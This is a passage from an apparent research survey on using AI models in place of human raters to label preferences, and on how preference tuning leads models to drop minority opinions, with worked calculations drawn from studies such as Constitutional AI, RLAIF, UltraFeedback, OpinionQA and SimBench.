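Bai and colleagues don't publish the probabilities for any pair, so the following numbers are invented. If the labeler gives "A" a probability of 4% and "B" 76%, with the other 20% on other text, rescaling the two to sum to 100% gives 5% and 95%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits this label exactly scores B higher than A by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94.

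Soft labels worked much better than hard ones in this version. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the choice the researchers made when they wrote the test questions. In another test, the models had to recognize harmful conversations, and the researchers kept only those that a crowdworker and an independent reviewer had both given the lowest or highest harm score. Neither test could show how the labeler treats conversations that people disagree about.

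In a second version, the labeler wrote out its reasoning before choosing. It usually stated which answer was better in that reasoning, so the probability that followed was close to 0% or 100% and no longer well calibrated. Chatbots trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a later limit of 40% to 60%, which turned a label of 98% into 60%, helped more.

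After clamping, most labels in this version would be close to 60/40, so a pair that everyone agrees on can have the same label as a pair that splits people 60 to 40. Clamping limits the reward gap implied by any one comparison to 0.41, which probably explains why it made training more stable, but it adds no information about disagreement.

The reward model learned harmlessness from 182,831 AI comparisons, one for each prompt, but it still learned helpfulness from 135,296 human comparisons. People also wrote the principles and the worked examples. Crowdworkers judged the finished chatbots and found them less harmful than earlier ones of similar helpfulness. Part of that improvement may come from a change of instructions. These crowdworkers had to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were harmless. The workers whose harm labels were used to train the earlier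 chatbots had simply chosen the less harmful answer, and they had often rewarded evasion.

### RLAIF and the order of the answers

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, tested AI labels directly against human labels of the same comparisons, which Constitutional AI had not done. It covered summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The researchers gave the labeler, PaLM 2, an instruction, a text and two candidate answers, then converted its probabilities for "1" and "2" into a soft label. In the version with written reasoning, the model first explained which answer was better, and the researchers added this explanation to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

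The order of the two summaries affected which one the AI labeler preferred. When Lee and colleagues swapped them, the largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position again, and so switched to the other summary, in 18% of cases. A smaller version did this in 21% of cases and the smallest in 56%. The largest model mostly repeated the first position, and the smaller two mostly repeated the second. To reduce this bias, the researchers had the model judge every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

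Averaging is sensible, but it can produce a soft label that looks like a division of opinion. Suppose the model gives summary A a 95% probability when it comes first and 25% when it comes second. The average is 60%, the same label a 60/40 split among people would produce, but here it reflects only the effect of order.

When people compared summaries, they preferred those from the model trained on AI labels and those from the model trained on human labels equally often. In the dialogue task, they rated 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost about 6 cents per comparison, compared with 67 cents for human labels. These are good reasons to use AI labels, but win rates and harmlessness rates measure average quality, so they can't show whether the labels preserved differences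 between raters.

Lee and colleagues also tried skipping the reward model. The AI labeler assigned a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average score weighted by those probabilities. An answer with a 50% probability of scoring 2 and a 50% probability of scoring 8 gets the same reward as one that is certain to score 5. Even if the labeler's probabilities matched the spread of human ratings, averaging would discard that spread.

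### GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback

In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used AI labels for a much broader range of requests. They collected about 64,000 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 saw all four answers together, along with a description of what each score meant, and had to give reasons for its scores. Cui and colleagues took these steps to reduce "subjectivity and randomness".

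The reward model uses the average of the four scores. An answer that scores 5 for truthfulness and honesty but 1 for the other two qualities gets an average of 3, the same as an answer that scores 3 on everything. People might disagree strongly about which answer is better, depending on how much they value truthfulness, but an equal-weight average fixes the weights in advance for everyone. In *Safe RLHF*, raters agreed less when they had to combine helpfulness and safety into one preference.

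To check GPT-4's labels, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, and with the students' majority 68.6% of the time. Any two students agreed on 55% to 58% of the pairs, and random judgments would agree 33% of the time. Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reflects collective human preferences better than individual ones.

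### Variation that remains in AI labels

A single AI labeler can label the same item differently depending on the principle it is given, the order of the responses, the wording of the prompt and the random sampling of its reasoning. This variation does not come from asking different people.

Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout. Many of the principles are similar, but some emphasize different things, such as suitability for families or not sounding preachy. Suppose 12 principles each lead the labeler to give answer A a probability of 95%, and the other four lead it to give A 10%. Over many similar pairs, the average label for A is 74%. If the researchers add four more principles of the second kind, the average falls to 61%, although nobody's opinion has changed. The average depends on how many principles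 of each kind the researchers write. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and recommend that a larger group of stakeholders redevelop them.

Changes in the prompt's wording can have similar effects. Across the prompts that Lee and colleagues tried for summaries, the labeler's agreement with human choices ranged from 69.8% to 78.0%, so the prompt alone must have changed at least 8% of the labels. In a separate comparison, people preferred summaries from a system trained with a detailed prompt and written reasoning over those from a system trained with a basic prompt 59% of the time. Researchers keep the prompt that works best, so the dataset doesn't show how the labels varied between prompts.

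Random sampling seems closest to polling a crowd because it produces many separate judgments of the same pair. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each comparison and averaged the resulting probabilities. Agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% with a single, non-random explanation to 76.2% with slightly random ones and 72.8% with the most random ones. In one example, about adopted kittens with a parasite, the more random explanation wrongly credited one summary with naming the diagnosis, Giardia, which only the other summary mentioned. At least some of this variation therefore comes from misreadings, so a developer who wants accurate labels has good reason to remove it.

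Most AI labelers are tuned models, whose answers tend to cover a narrower range of opinion than those of base models. Using several different models adds variation, but the models' disagreements may not match those between people.

### A 60/40 pair with a 95/5 label

Suppose that 60 of 100 people prefer answer A and 40 prefer B, and that an AI labeler gives A a probability of 95%. The total variation distance between the human split and the AI label is 0.35. A reward model that fits the AI label scores A 2.94 higher than B, about seven times the 0.41 gap that would represent the human split.

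The label may still be well calibrated in the sense that Bai and colleagues tested. For example, 100 such pairs might each divide people 60 to 40. If the labeler assigns 95% to its chosen answer every time, and that answer is the more popular one in 95 of the pairs, its confidence is exactly right. But its probabilities don't match the 60 to 40 split in any of the 100 pairs. Like the 94% in Dawid and Skene's model, the 95% is the probability that an answer is correct, not the share of people who chose it.

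A labeler that was better at identifying the majority's choice would be further from the human split. If it could always identify that choice, a well-calibrated probability would be 100%, and its distance from the human distribution would rise to 0.40. Researchers could avoid this by asking the model a different question, such as what share of people would choose each answer.

This also explains how agreement with the majority can rise while information about the minority disappears. The table compares three labelers that each pick one answer every time the 60/40 pair comes up. Distance is the total variation distance between the human split and the distribution of the labeler's choices over many repetitions.

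| Labeler | Agreement with a random rater | Agreement with the majority | Distance from the human split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 60% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Chooses A 95% of the time | 59% | 95% | 0.35 |
| Chooses A 60% of the time | 52% | 60% | 0 |

The labeler that reproduces the human split does worst on both measures of agreement. It agrees with a random rater 52% of the time, as often as two random raters agree with each other. The labeler that always chooses A seems better than a human rater, but it could give the same labels if the raters were split 95 to 5.

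If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a labeler that always chooses A agrees with one rater 60% of the time and with the majority of three raters 65% of the time, because a majority of three picks the popular answer more often than one person does. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4's agreement similarly rose from 59.7% with individual raters to 68.6% with the majority. This rise is good evidence that GPT-4 often chose the more popular answer, but it would occur even if GPT-4 had no information about how many people disagreed.

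The way researchers select test items can also hide the loss. For summaries, Lee and colleagues measured agreement only on comparisons where the human rater was highly confident. They compared the labeler's 78% agreement with human raters to a rate of 73% to 77% between people, but the human figure was not restricted to these clear cases. Their measure also converts soft labels to hard ones, so a 51/49 label counts the same as a 99/1 label for the same answer.

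### Detailed definitions and consistent labels

These labelers are now several generations old, and later projects have used AI labels for other purposes. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) used a written constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to generate training data for a safety filter. In 2026, Fang and colleagues trained their reward model partly on labels from other models. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a workflow at Cisco that uses AI labels to train and test filters for harmful conversations. None of these projects shows how developers of the leading chatbots now collect their preference labels.

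Berlin and Swanda also make the strongest case for replacing human raters. They argue that a short definition of a category such as harassment leaves too many cases open, so each rater fills the gaps differently. A definition that covers these cases is too long for a person to keep in mind. Their definition of harassment has more than 300 lines, with required elements, exceptions and worked examples. A language model can read the whole document for each conversation and apply a revised version immediately, while human raters would need retraining.

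In one test, three people and three models from different companies read the same detailed definitions and judged whether the user intended harm in each of 392 conversations. For non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous on 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for the models. The differences were much smaller for hate speech (2.3% and 1.4%) and harassment (4.3% and 3.8%). The harassment percentages correspond to about 17 and 15 conversations, so they show little difference between people and models.

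Berlin and Swanda then examined the 91 cases where most raters and most models gave different answers, and found two common mistakes by the raters. Some raters put a conversation in one category, such as financial harm, without marking it as non-violent crime too. Others reacted to alarming words without applying the definition, for example by flagging a death threat that had no identifiable target. If such errors explain most human disagreement, a model that avoids them removes noise rather than differences of opinion.

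The detailed definitions also made models more consistent with each other. On real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether the content was harassment in 47 of every 1,000 cases when given a paragraph-long definition, and in 1.5 when given the full one. The largest reduction for any pair of models was 57-fold. When models do disagree, an AI system traces the conflict to a passage in the definition and drafts a correction for a person to review. This lets people inspect the reasons for a label, whereas nobody can work out the standard behind 100,000 human preferences by reading them.

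This argument is good when a definition is supposed to settle the question, but the evidence has gaps. Cisco sells AI security products, and the two researchers judged the raters' mistakes against their own company's definitions. More importantly, the 91 cases are conversations on which the human majority differed from the model majority, and the raters may have agreed with each other on some of them. The analysis therefore doesn't show what share of the disagreement among raters comes from misapplied definitions. Asking raters to review their own labels, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did in VariErr, would be a more direct test.

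Labels can also be consistent but wrong, so agreement among labelers and agreement with experts are separate measures. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou et al., 2024) found that human raters matched domain experts about 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for a system of several AI labelers. The AI labelers were older models, so the comparison may not hold today.

The choice of definition affected the labels more than the choice of model. When GPT-5.4 applied different companies' definitions of non-violent crime to the same conversations, the labels from any two definitions differed in 209 to 587 of every 1,000 cases. When three models applied a single definition, they did not all agree on only 84 of every 1,000. A developer can get very consistent labels from any one of these definitions without learning which definition to use.

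### Discretion that principles leave open

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study how much judgment a set of principles leaves to whoever applies it. They compare raters to judges, who must often decide which of two legal principles matters more. In one of their examples, a tired user asks a chatbot for health advice. One answer lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumor as possible causes, another sends the user to a doctor, and a third says not to worry. Two raters who accept the same principles may choose different answers if one puts accuracy first and the other puts reducing anxiety first.

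To measure how often principles conflict, Buyl and colleagues took pairs of answers from two datasets with human safety labels, one of them Anthropic's. For each pair, they asked GPT-4o which answer better followed each of the 21 seed principles of Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project on involving the public in choosing a chatbot's principles. GPT-4o could also choose neither. In 15% to 20% of the pairs, some principles favored one answer and others favored the other. The principles alone don't settle these pairs, so in Constitutional AI the label may depend on which principle is randomly drawn.

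The researchers then estimated how each rater or model ranked the principles. They counted how often each one chose the response favored by one principle over the response favored by another, and used these counts to score the principles with the same kind of formula that reward models use. In Anthropic's dataset, the human labels gave high priority to avoiding racism and sexism and rejecting cruelty. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 gave more priority to supporting democracy, human rights and non-Western views. GPT-4o ranked about 35% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human labels, and DeepSeek-V3 about 53%. On the second dataset, the differences were smaller, at 25% for GPT-4o and 16% for DeepSeek-V3. If an AI labeler applies its own ranking to every comparison, it replaces a group's varied priorities with a single set that no person chose.

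Buyl and colleagues also found that when the principles agreed, human labels in Anthropic's dataset went against them 28.9% of the time. They call these choices arbitrary, which fits Berlin and Swanda's view that raters often fail to apply a standard. But the raters had never seen these 21 principles. Some may have had good reasons that were not on the list, or have followed the older instructions that led crowdworkers to reward evasive answers. GPT-4o also decided what each principle implied, and applying a vague principle such as rejecting cruelty takes judgment. GPT-4o's own choices went against the principles less than 1% of the time, which is expected when the same model makes the choices and interprets the principles. The 28.9% therefore partly measures how often people disagree with GPT-4o.

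Berlin and Swanda's definitions answer part of this objection, because their 300 lines of rulings and exceptions leave much less open than the short principles Buyl and colleagues tested. But they still leave some discretion. The best models disagreed 191 times on the real conversations, and a check of a random sample found that most of these cases were truly ambiguous. Typically, each model cited a different passage of the same definition, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

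The detailed definitions also contain choices their writers made earlier. Cisco's team found, while writing its definitions, that its own documents contradicted each other on whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance can be harassment. The team debated the question and wrote down a ruling. Every labeler that follows the document now gives the same answer, and anyone with access to it can see and challenge the ruling. This is more accountable than leaving the choice to unknown raters, but agreement between labelers shows only that they follow the ruling, not that people accept it.

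### Policy questions and preference questions

Whether an AI labeler loses useful information depends on what the label is supposed to record. Berlin and Swanda cite Röttger and colleagues, who in 2022 distinguished prescriptive labeling, in which raters apply one specified belief, from descriptive labeling, which records the raters' own beliefs. A filter that enforces a company's rule on death threats needs prescriptive labels. If the rule requires an identifiable target and 40% of raters ignore that requirement, the developer should correct their labels or clarify the rule, and a consistent AI labeler may well be the better choice.

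The better answer for the parent whose daughter is hiding in her room depends on what people want. Some parents may want to be asked for more details, and others may want advice immediately. If 40% prefer one answer after reading both carefully, that share is part of the result. A more detailed definition of "helpful" would make the labels agree without changing what those parents prefer.

Many safety labels involve both kinds of question. In the DICES conversation about the "lynching tree", every labeler could use a detailed definition to determine whether the chatbot's cheerful reply counts as unsafe. But Black raters called the reply unsafe far more often than White raters did. The people writing the definition need to know that before they decide, and they will not find out if an AI labeler supplies all the labels.

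Some of the 16 principles in Constitutional AI also refer to what people think. Under one, the labeler chooses the answer least likely to offend "a socially-aware audience", and under another, an answer that is socially acceptable. To apply either one correctly, a labeler needs to know how an audience would react. Human ratings are direct evidence of that reaction, whereas a language model's choice is a prediction that someone still has to check against people's answers.

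## How preference tuning narrows the range of opinions a model expresses

Most AI labelers are tuned models, which start as base models that only predict text and are then trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. If this training teaches a model to give the most popular answer, the model will have lost much of the spread of human opinion before it labels anything. Survey questions are a good test of this because pollsters have asked them of thousands of people and published the share who chose each answer.

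### OpinionQA

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made the first large measurement of this kind. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 US polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life. For each question, they calculated how the public as a whole and each of 60 demographic groups had answered. They gave the resulting test, OpinionQA, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

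Each model received a question with answer options labeled A, B, C and so on. The researchers recorded the probability that the model's next token would be each letter, excluded the option to refuse, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

Santurkar and colleagues compared the model's distribution with the public's using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. They chose it because total variation distance ignores the order of the options. If everyone answers "a great deal", total variation distance gives the same score to a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all". They divided the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1.

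Suppose the public splits 40/30/20/10 over four ordered options. If a model always gives the first option, matching the public would mean moving 30% of its probability one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, for a total distance of 1.0. The largest possible distance is 3, so the model scores 1 − 1.0/3 = 0.67. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.83, although it contains no information about the public.

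On this measure, OpenAI's tuned models matched public opinion less closely than its base models did. The table compares a base model with text-davinci-003, whose training included RLHF.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The tuned model is closer to liberals than to conservatives, and Santurkar and colleagues report a shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy respondents. But the tuned model is further from every group in the table, including liberals, than the base model is, probably mainly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it gave President Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which no group of Americans did. With two options, a 99/1 split has an entropy of 0.08 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for a 60/40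 split.

To check whether the model was unrepresentative or merely too uniform, the researchers kept only each group's most popular answer to each question. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers resembled the most popular answers among liberals and moderates. Comparing only the most popular answers would have made the model seem to represent Democrats well, because that comparison leaves out Democrats who disagree with the majority of their party.

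These results are weaker evidence about tuning than they first appear. The two models in the table differ in more than tuning, because text-davinci-003 descends from a different base model. AI21's tuned model scored almost the same as its base model (0.804 and 0.810 for moderates), so tuning doesn't always have this effect. The measure also gives higher scores to flat distributions. The base model ada, which has 350 million parameters, scored 0.822 for moderates, higher than davinci, which is 500 times larger. Ada probably scored well because it spread its probability widely, not because it had learned more about American opinion.

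### GlobalOpinionQA

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from two cross-national surveys. They put the questions to one Anthropic model trained with both RLHF and Constitutional AI, and compared the probability it gave each answer with the share of respondents in each country who chose that answer.

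One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of survey respondents in the United States chose it, as did 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia. The total variation distance between the model and the public is therefore at least 0.39 for the United States and 0.81 for Russia. If this model replaced a pool of Russian raters, its labels would show nearly unanimous support for a view that at most 17% of them hold.

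Across the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages. Telling the model to answer as a Russian brought it closer to Russian opinion overall, but sometimes its answers moved from one extreme to another. It then called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, while about 31% of Russians say it is.

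Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. But they note that RLHF models generally spread their probability less evenly over the options than pretrained models do. Tuning may therefore concentrate a model's answers without changing which country they are closest to. The study's main results cover only one tuned model, so they aren't enough to establish this.

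### SimBench

*SimBench* compares base and tuned models much more broadly. It combines 20 datasets, including OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA, ChaosNLI and DICES, with others on moral dilemmas, gambles, personality and general knowledge. The researchers tested 45 models on how well they could predict the distribution of a group's answers. The score for each question is

S = 100 × (1 − d/u)

where d is the total variation distance between the predicted and human distributions, and u is the average distance, across that dataset, between the human distributions and an even spread over the options. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that always predicts an even spread scores about 0 on average. If u is 0.3 and a prediction is 0.2 from the human distribution, it scores 33.

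The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, while the best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9. Ten models scored below 0. Tuned models therefore hold the top places, which seems to conflict with OpinionQA's results. The conflict largely disappears when the questions are sorted by how much people disagree about them.

The researchers compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models, grouping the questions by normalized entropy, which is the entropy of the human answers divided by the maximum possible for that number of options. On the questions with the most agreement, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. With two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24, so a 90/10 question (0.47) falls in the range where tuning helps and a 60/40 question (0.97)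 in the range where it hurts.

The correlation between human entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.94, but it was calculated from averages of many questions, so it doesn't show how closely the two are related on a single question. In a regression on individual questions, human entropy, the dataset and the model together explained only 17% of the variation in distance.

Base models also have an advantage on divided questions. When human answers are spread almost evenly, a model that spreads its probability evenly will be close to them, even if it has learned nothing about people. Several base models scored little better overall than an even spread would, including Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 1.2. Their better results on divided questions show that tuned models are too narrow there, but not that base models accurately represent human disagreement.

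### The benefit and the cost of tuning

The *SimBench* researchers tried to separate two effects of tuning with a mediation analysis, which splits an overall effect into a part that works through a chosen variable and a remainder. The variable here was the entropy of the model's predictions. Two regressions, which controlled for human entropy, model family and dataset, gave the following estimates:

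- Tuning lowered the normalized entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11.
- Each additional unit of entropy went with a score 15.6 points higher, so the loss of entropy cost 1.74 points.
- With entropy held constant, tuning raised the score by 6.46 points.
- The net effect was a gain of 4.72 points.

*SimBench* attributes the 6.46-point gain mainly to better instruction-following. That is plausible, but the analysis didn't measure instruction-following, so the figure includes the effects of everything tuning changed apart from entropy. The 1.74-point loss from lower entropy is an average over all questions. Lower entropy moves predictions closer to human answers when people agree and further away when they don't, so the loss is probably larger on contested questions.

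Some of the worst results were on questions about manipulating others and about conspiracy theories, where even the best models often did worse than predicting an even spread of answers. *SimBench* suggests that safety training makes such views harder to simulate. If so, an AI labeler would be least reliable about people whose opinions its developers discourage. However, humor ratings were also among the worst results, and it is less obvious why safety training would affect those.

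### Different questions for base and tuned models

The researchers questioned the two kinds of model differently, which further complicates the comparison. For base models, they ended the prompt where an answer letter should come next and read the probability of each letter. They told tuned models to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option and to write down the percentages, producing what is called a verbalized distribution.

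A base model continues a text, so the probabilities of the possible continuations are a natural way to measure its distribution. In a tuned model, those probabilities are a poor guide to human opinion. When the researchers tried both written percentages and letter probabilities on tuned models, the percentages scored higher for every model, and the letter probabilities often scored far below 0.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found a similar gap on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between model and human distributions was 0.011 to 0.023 when models estimated the whole distribution, and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. A tuned model can therefore contain more information about disagreement than its single answers show.

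The effect of tuning measured in *SimBench* includes the effect of changing the question, since a tuned model forecasts a group's answers while a base model only continues a text. The results also probably understate how narrow a tuned model is when it labels in the usual way, because a typical AI labeler gives its own verdict or its probabilities for "A" and "B", which is closer to the method on which tuned models did badly.

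### Newer models

The newest models in *SimBench* date from the first half of 2025, but later studies suggest that the problem persists. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. Across 14 models, they found that the models put too much probability on a few of the many valid answers.

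*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) used GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to simulate participants in social science experiments. In one experiment, each of the three models produced a pair of conditions with no variation between simulated participants. All three distorted the human distributions more than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the smaller model from which the researchers built their own. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may itself have had instruction tuning, so this result can't be treated as a comparison between a base and a tuned model.

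Answers that vary too little can also make experiments seem more decisive than they are. Researchers often measure an effect by Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If two groups differ by 1 point and the standard deviation is 2, d is 0.5. If simulated participants also differ by 1 point but have a standard deviation of 0.5, d is 2. The average error in d was 0.8 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and between 1.3 and 3.9 for the three larger models.

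Other results are much better. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 came within a total variation distance of about 0.06 of European opinion surveys when their prompts included a few examples. On a set of new questions, the distances were 0.037 and 0.033. These studies used different questions and methods, so their figures aren't directly comparable with each other or with *SimBench*. But Claude Opus 5.5 did well in one study and badly in the other, so the task and how researchers pose it evidently matter a great deal.

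### Why reward training favors the majority

Part of the narrowing follows from the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned and starting models, where developers choose the value of β. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyze the best possible solution to this objective, using a formula they credit to Rafailov and colleagues:

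P<sub>tuned</sub>(y) ∝ P<sub>start</sub>(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and ∝ means that the products still have to be divided by their sum to add up to 1. The starting model has usually already had supervised tuning.

With only two answers, A and B, the formula is easy to derive. Moving a little probability from B to A gains reward in proportion to r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>. It also adds to the penalty, in proportion to β times the difference between A's current log odds and its log odds in the starting model. The best balance is the point where gain and cost are equal:

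ln(odds of A after tuning) = ln(odds of A at the start) + (r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)/β

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, so that an accurate reward model scores it higher by ln(1.5), or 0.405. Suppose also that the starting model gives A 60% of the time, and that β is 0.1. Dividing the gap by β gives 4.05, which multiplies the odds of A by e<sup>4.05</sup>, or 1.5<sup>10</sup>. The odds rise from 1.5 to about 86 to 1, and the probability of A from 60% to 98.9%. The table shows how the result depends on the starting model and on β.

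| Probability of A at the start | β | Probability of A after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 98.9% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98.3% |
| 60% | 1 | 69.2% |
| 50% | 1 | 60.0% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.5% |

When β is small, the starting model has little effect here because the penalty is too weak to offset even a modest difference in reward. When β is 1 and the starting model is at 60%, the result is 69% because the majority is counted twice, once in the starting model and once in the reward. Of the five cases, only the one with an even start and a β of 1 reproduces the raters' 60/40 split.

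The reward model is accurate in all these cases, so more or better preference labels would not solve the problem. A reward model that exaggerates agreement, as one trained on majority votes does, makes the problem worse. Stopping training short of the optimum leaves more spread in the model's opinions than the table shows.

In this simple case, the information about the split is still recoverable. Developers can flatten a model's choices by raising the temperature, a setting that divides the log odds before the model picks an answer. At a temperature of 10, the 98.9% in the first row would fall to 61%. This could work for a single-letter answer if developers knew the right temperature, but ordinary text consists of many tokens, and a high temperature flattens the choice of every one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that raising the temperature moved much of the probability to invalid continuations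 rather than to valid ones the model had underweighted.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this problem "preference collapse", in which a model almost completely disregards minority preferences. Without a Kullback–Leibler penalty in training, the model would always give the answer with the highest reward, even when people split 51 to 49. Their main concern, however, is the influence of the starting model. The last row of the table shows that if the starting model almost never gives A, tuning with a β of 1 barely changes that, even though most raters prefer A. Collapse can therefore suppress the majority's view as well as the minority's. Replacing the penalty with related measures of divergence doesn't remove the bias.

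To see whether real starting models are so lopsided, they generated two responses to each prompt with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the responses' probabilities. One response often had nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more balanced. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer response is usually far less probable than a shorter one. Two responses can also express the same opinion in different words. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a strong bias between particular texts than between opinions. Single-letter survey answers avoid both problems.

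Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with an entropy bonus, chosen so that the best solution gives each answer in proportion to exp(r). A reward gap of ln(1.5) would then produce a 60/40 split whatever the starting model. When the bonus applied to every possible text, OPT-1.3B wrote nonsense, because almost all strings of tokens are meaningless and the bonus encouraged the model to try them. Limiting the bonus to responses that the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability was more practical, and reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. These figures measure fidelity to the reward model rather than to people, so the method still depends on a reward model that has learned how people divide.

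When people split 60/40 on a question, a chatbot that always gives the majority's answer satisfies more of them than one that reproduces the split. A developer who wants good answers therefore has little reason to make the chatbot match the split. This becomes a problem when the developer uses the same chatbot as a labeler in place of many raters, because the labels were supposed to record the views of the other 40% too.

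### Narrowing without a reward model

Supervised tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, normally comes before reward training and can also narrow a model's output. OpenAI's text-davinci-001 had only supervised tuning on answers written by people, yet it scored 0.716 for moderates on OpinionQA, compared with 0.792 for davinci. Jang and colleagues also found that output narrowed stage by stage during tuning.

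*SimBench* reports scores for OLMo-2 models at different stages of training. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 13.8 as a base model, −20.5 after supervised tuning and 9.4 after preference training. The 32-billion version's score fell from 15.9 to 11.3 after supervised tuning, then rose to 19.8 after preference training. Preference training lowered the score further only in the 7-billion version. The scores measure accuracy, not entropy. The tuned models, unlike the base models, had to write percentages, so some of the drop after supervised tuning may reflect trouble with that task.

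Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, measured the concentration more directly in Llama 2 and OLMo models after RLHF. When generating text, these models gave their most likely next token an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. Of 100 responses to the same prompt, an average of 60 contained the same run of ten tokens. The tuned models were slightly less confident than the base models on text written by people, so their higher confidence was specific to text they generated. RLHF usually follows supervised tuning, and these figures don't separate the effects of the two stages.

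A model trained to imitate a 60/40 mix of answers can learn to reproduce that mix, just as a reward model can, so imitation doesn't necessarily narrow the range of opinions a model expresses. The range shrinks when the examples are less varied than people's opinions, for instance because a small team wrote them to shared guidelines or another tuned model generated them. It can also shrink if the model memorizes the examples.

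Results from a model called Centaur support this explanation. Its developers trained the Llama-3.1-70B base model on the choices people had made in a large collection of psychology experiments. On *SimBench*, Centaur scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned version's scores fell as human disagreement grew, while Centaur's rose.

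## Whether a language model can predict where raters will split

A tuned model that gives only the majority's answer could still be useful if it also showed which items divide people, because a developer could then send those items to human raters. Ni and colleagues tested this on five datasets. In one, raters judged whether posts from the social network Gab were hate speech. In three others, taken from a collection of Reddit comments called GoEmotions, raters judged whether a comment expressed a positive, a negative or an ambiguous emotion. The fifth is HelpSteer2. The researchers kept only items with at least four raters, because one dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong answer.

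They took 1,000 random items and 200 high-disagreement items from each dataset. An item counted as high-disagreement if at least two raters dissented and the minority cast between a third and a half of the votes. They used the correlation of variances on the random items to check whether a model correctly ranks items by how much people disagree, and total variation distance on both sets to check how closely its predictions match the actual split.

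The models came in five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. At each size, the researchers tested an ordinary chat model that answered directly, the same model reasoning step by step before it answered, and a reasoning model. They also varied how the model gave its estimate and whether the prompt included five examples showing how human raters had split. That makes 60 setups, although they skipped repeated sampling with the largest models because of the cost.

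### Written estimates and step-by-step reasoning

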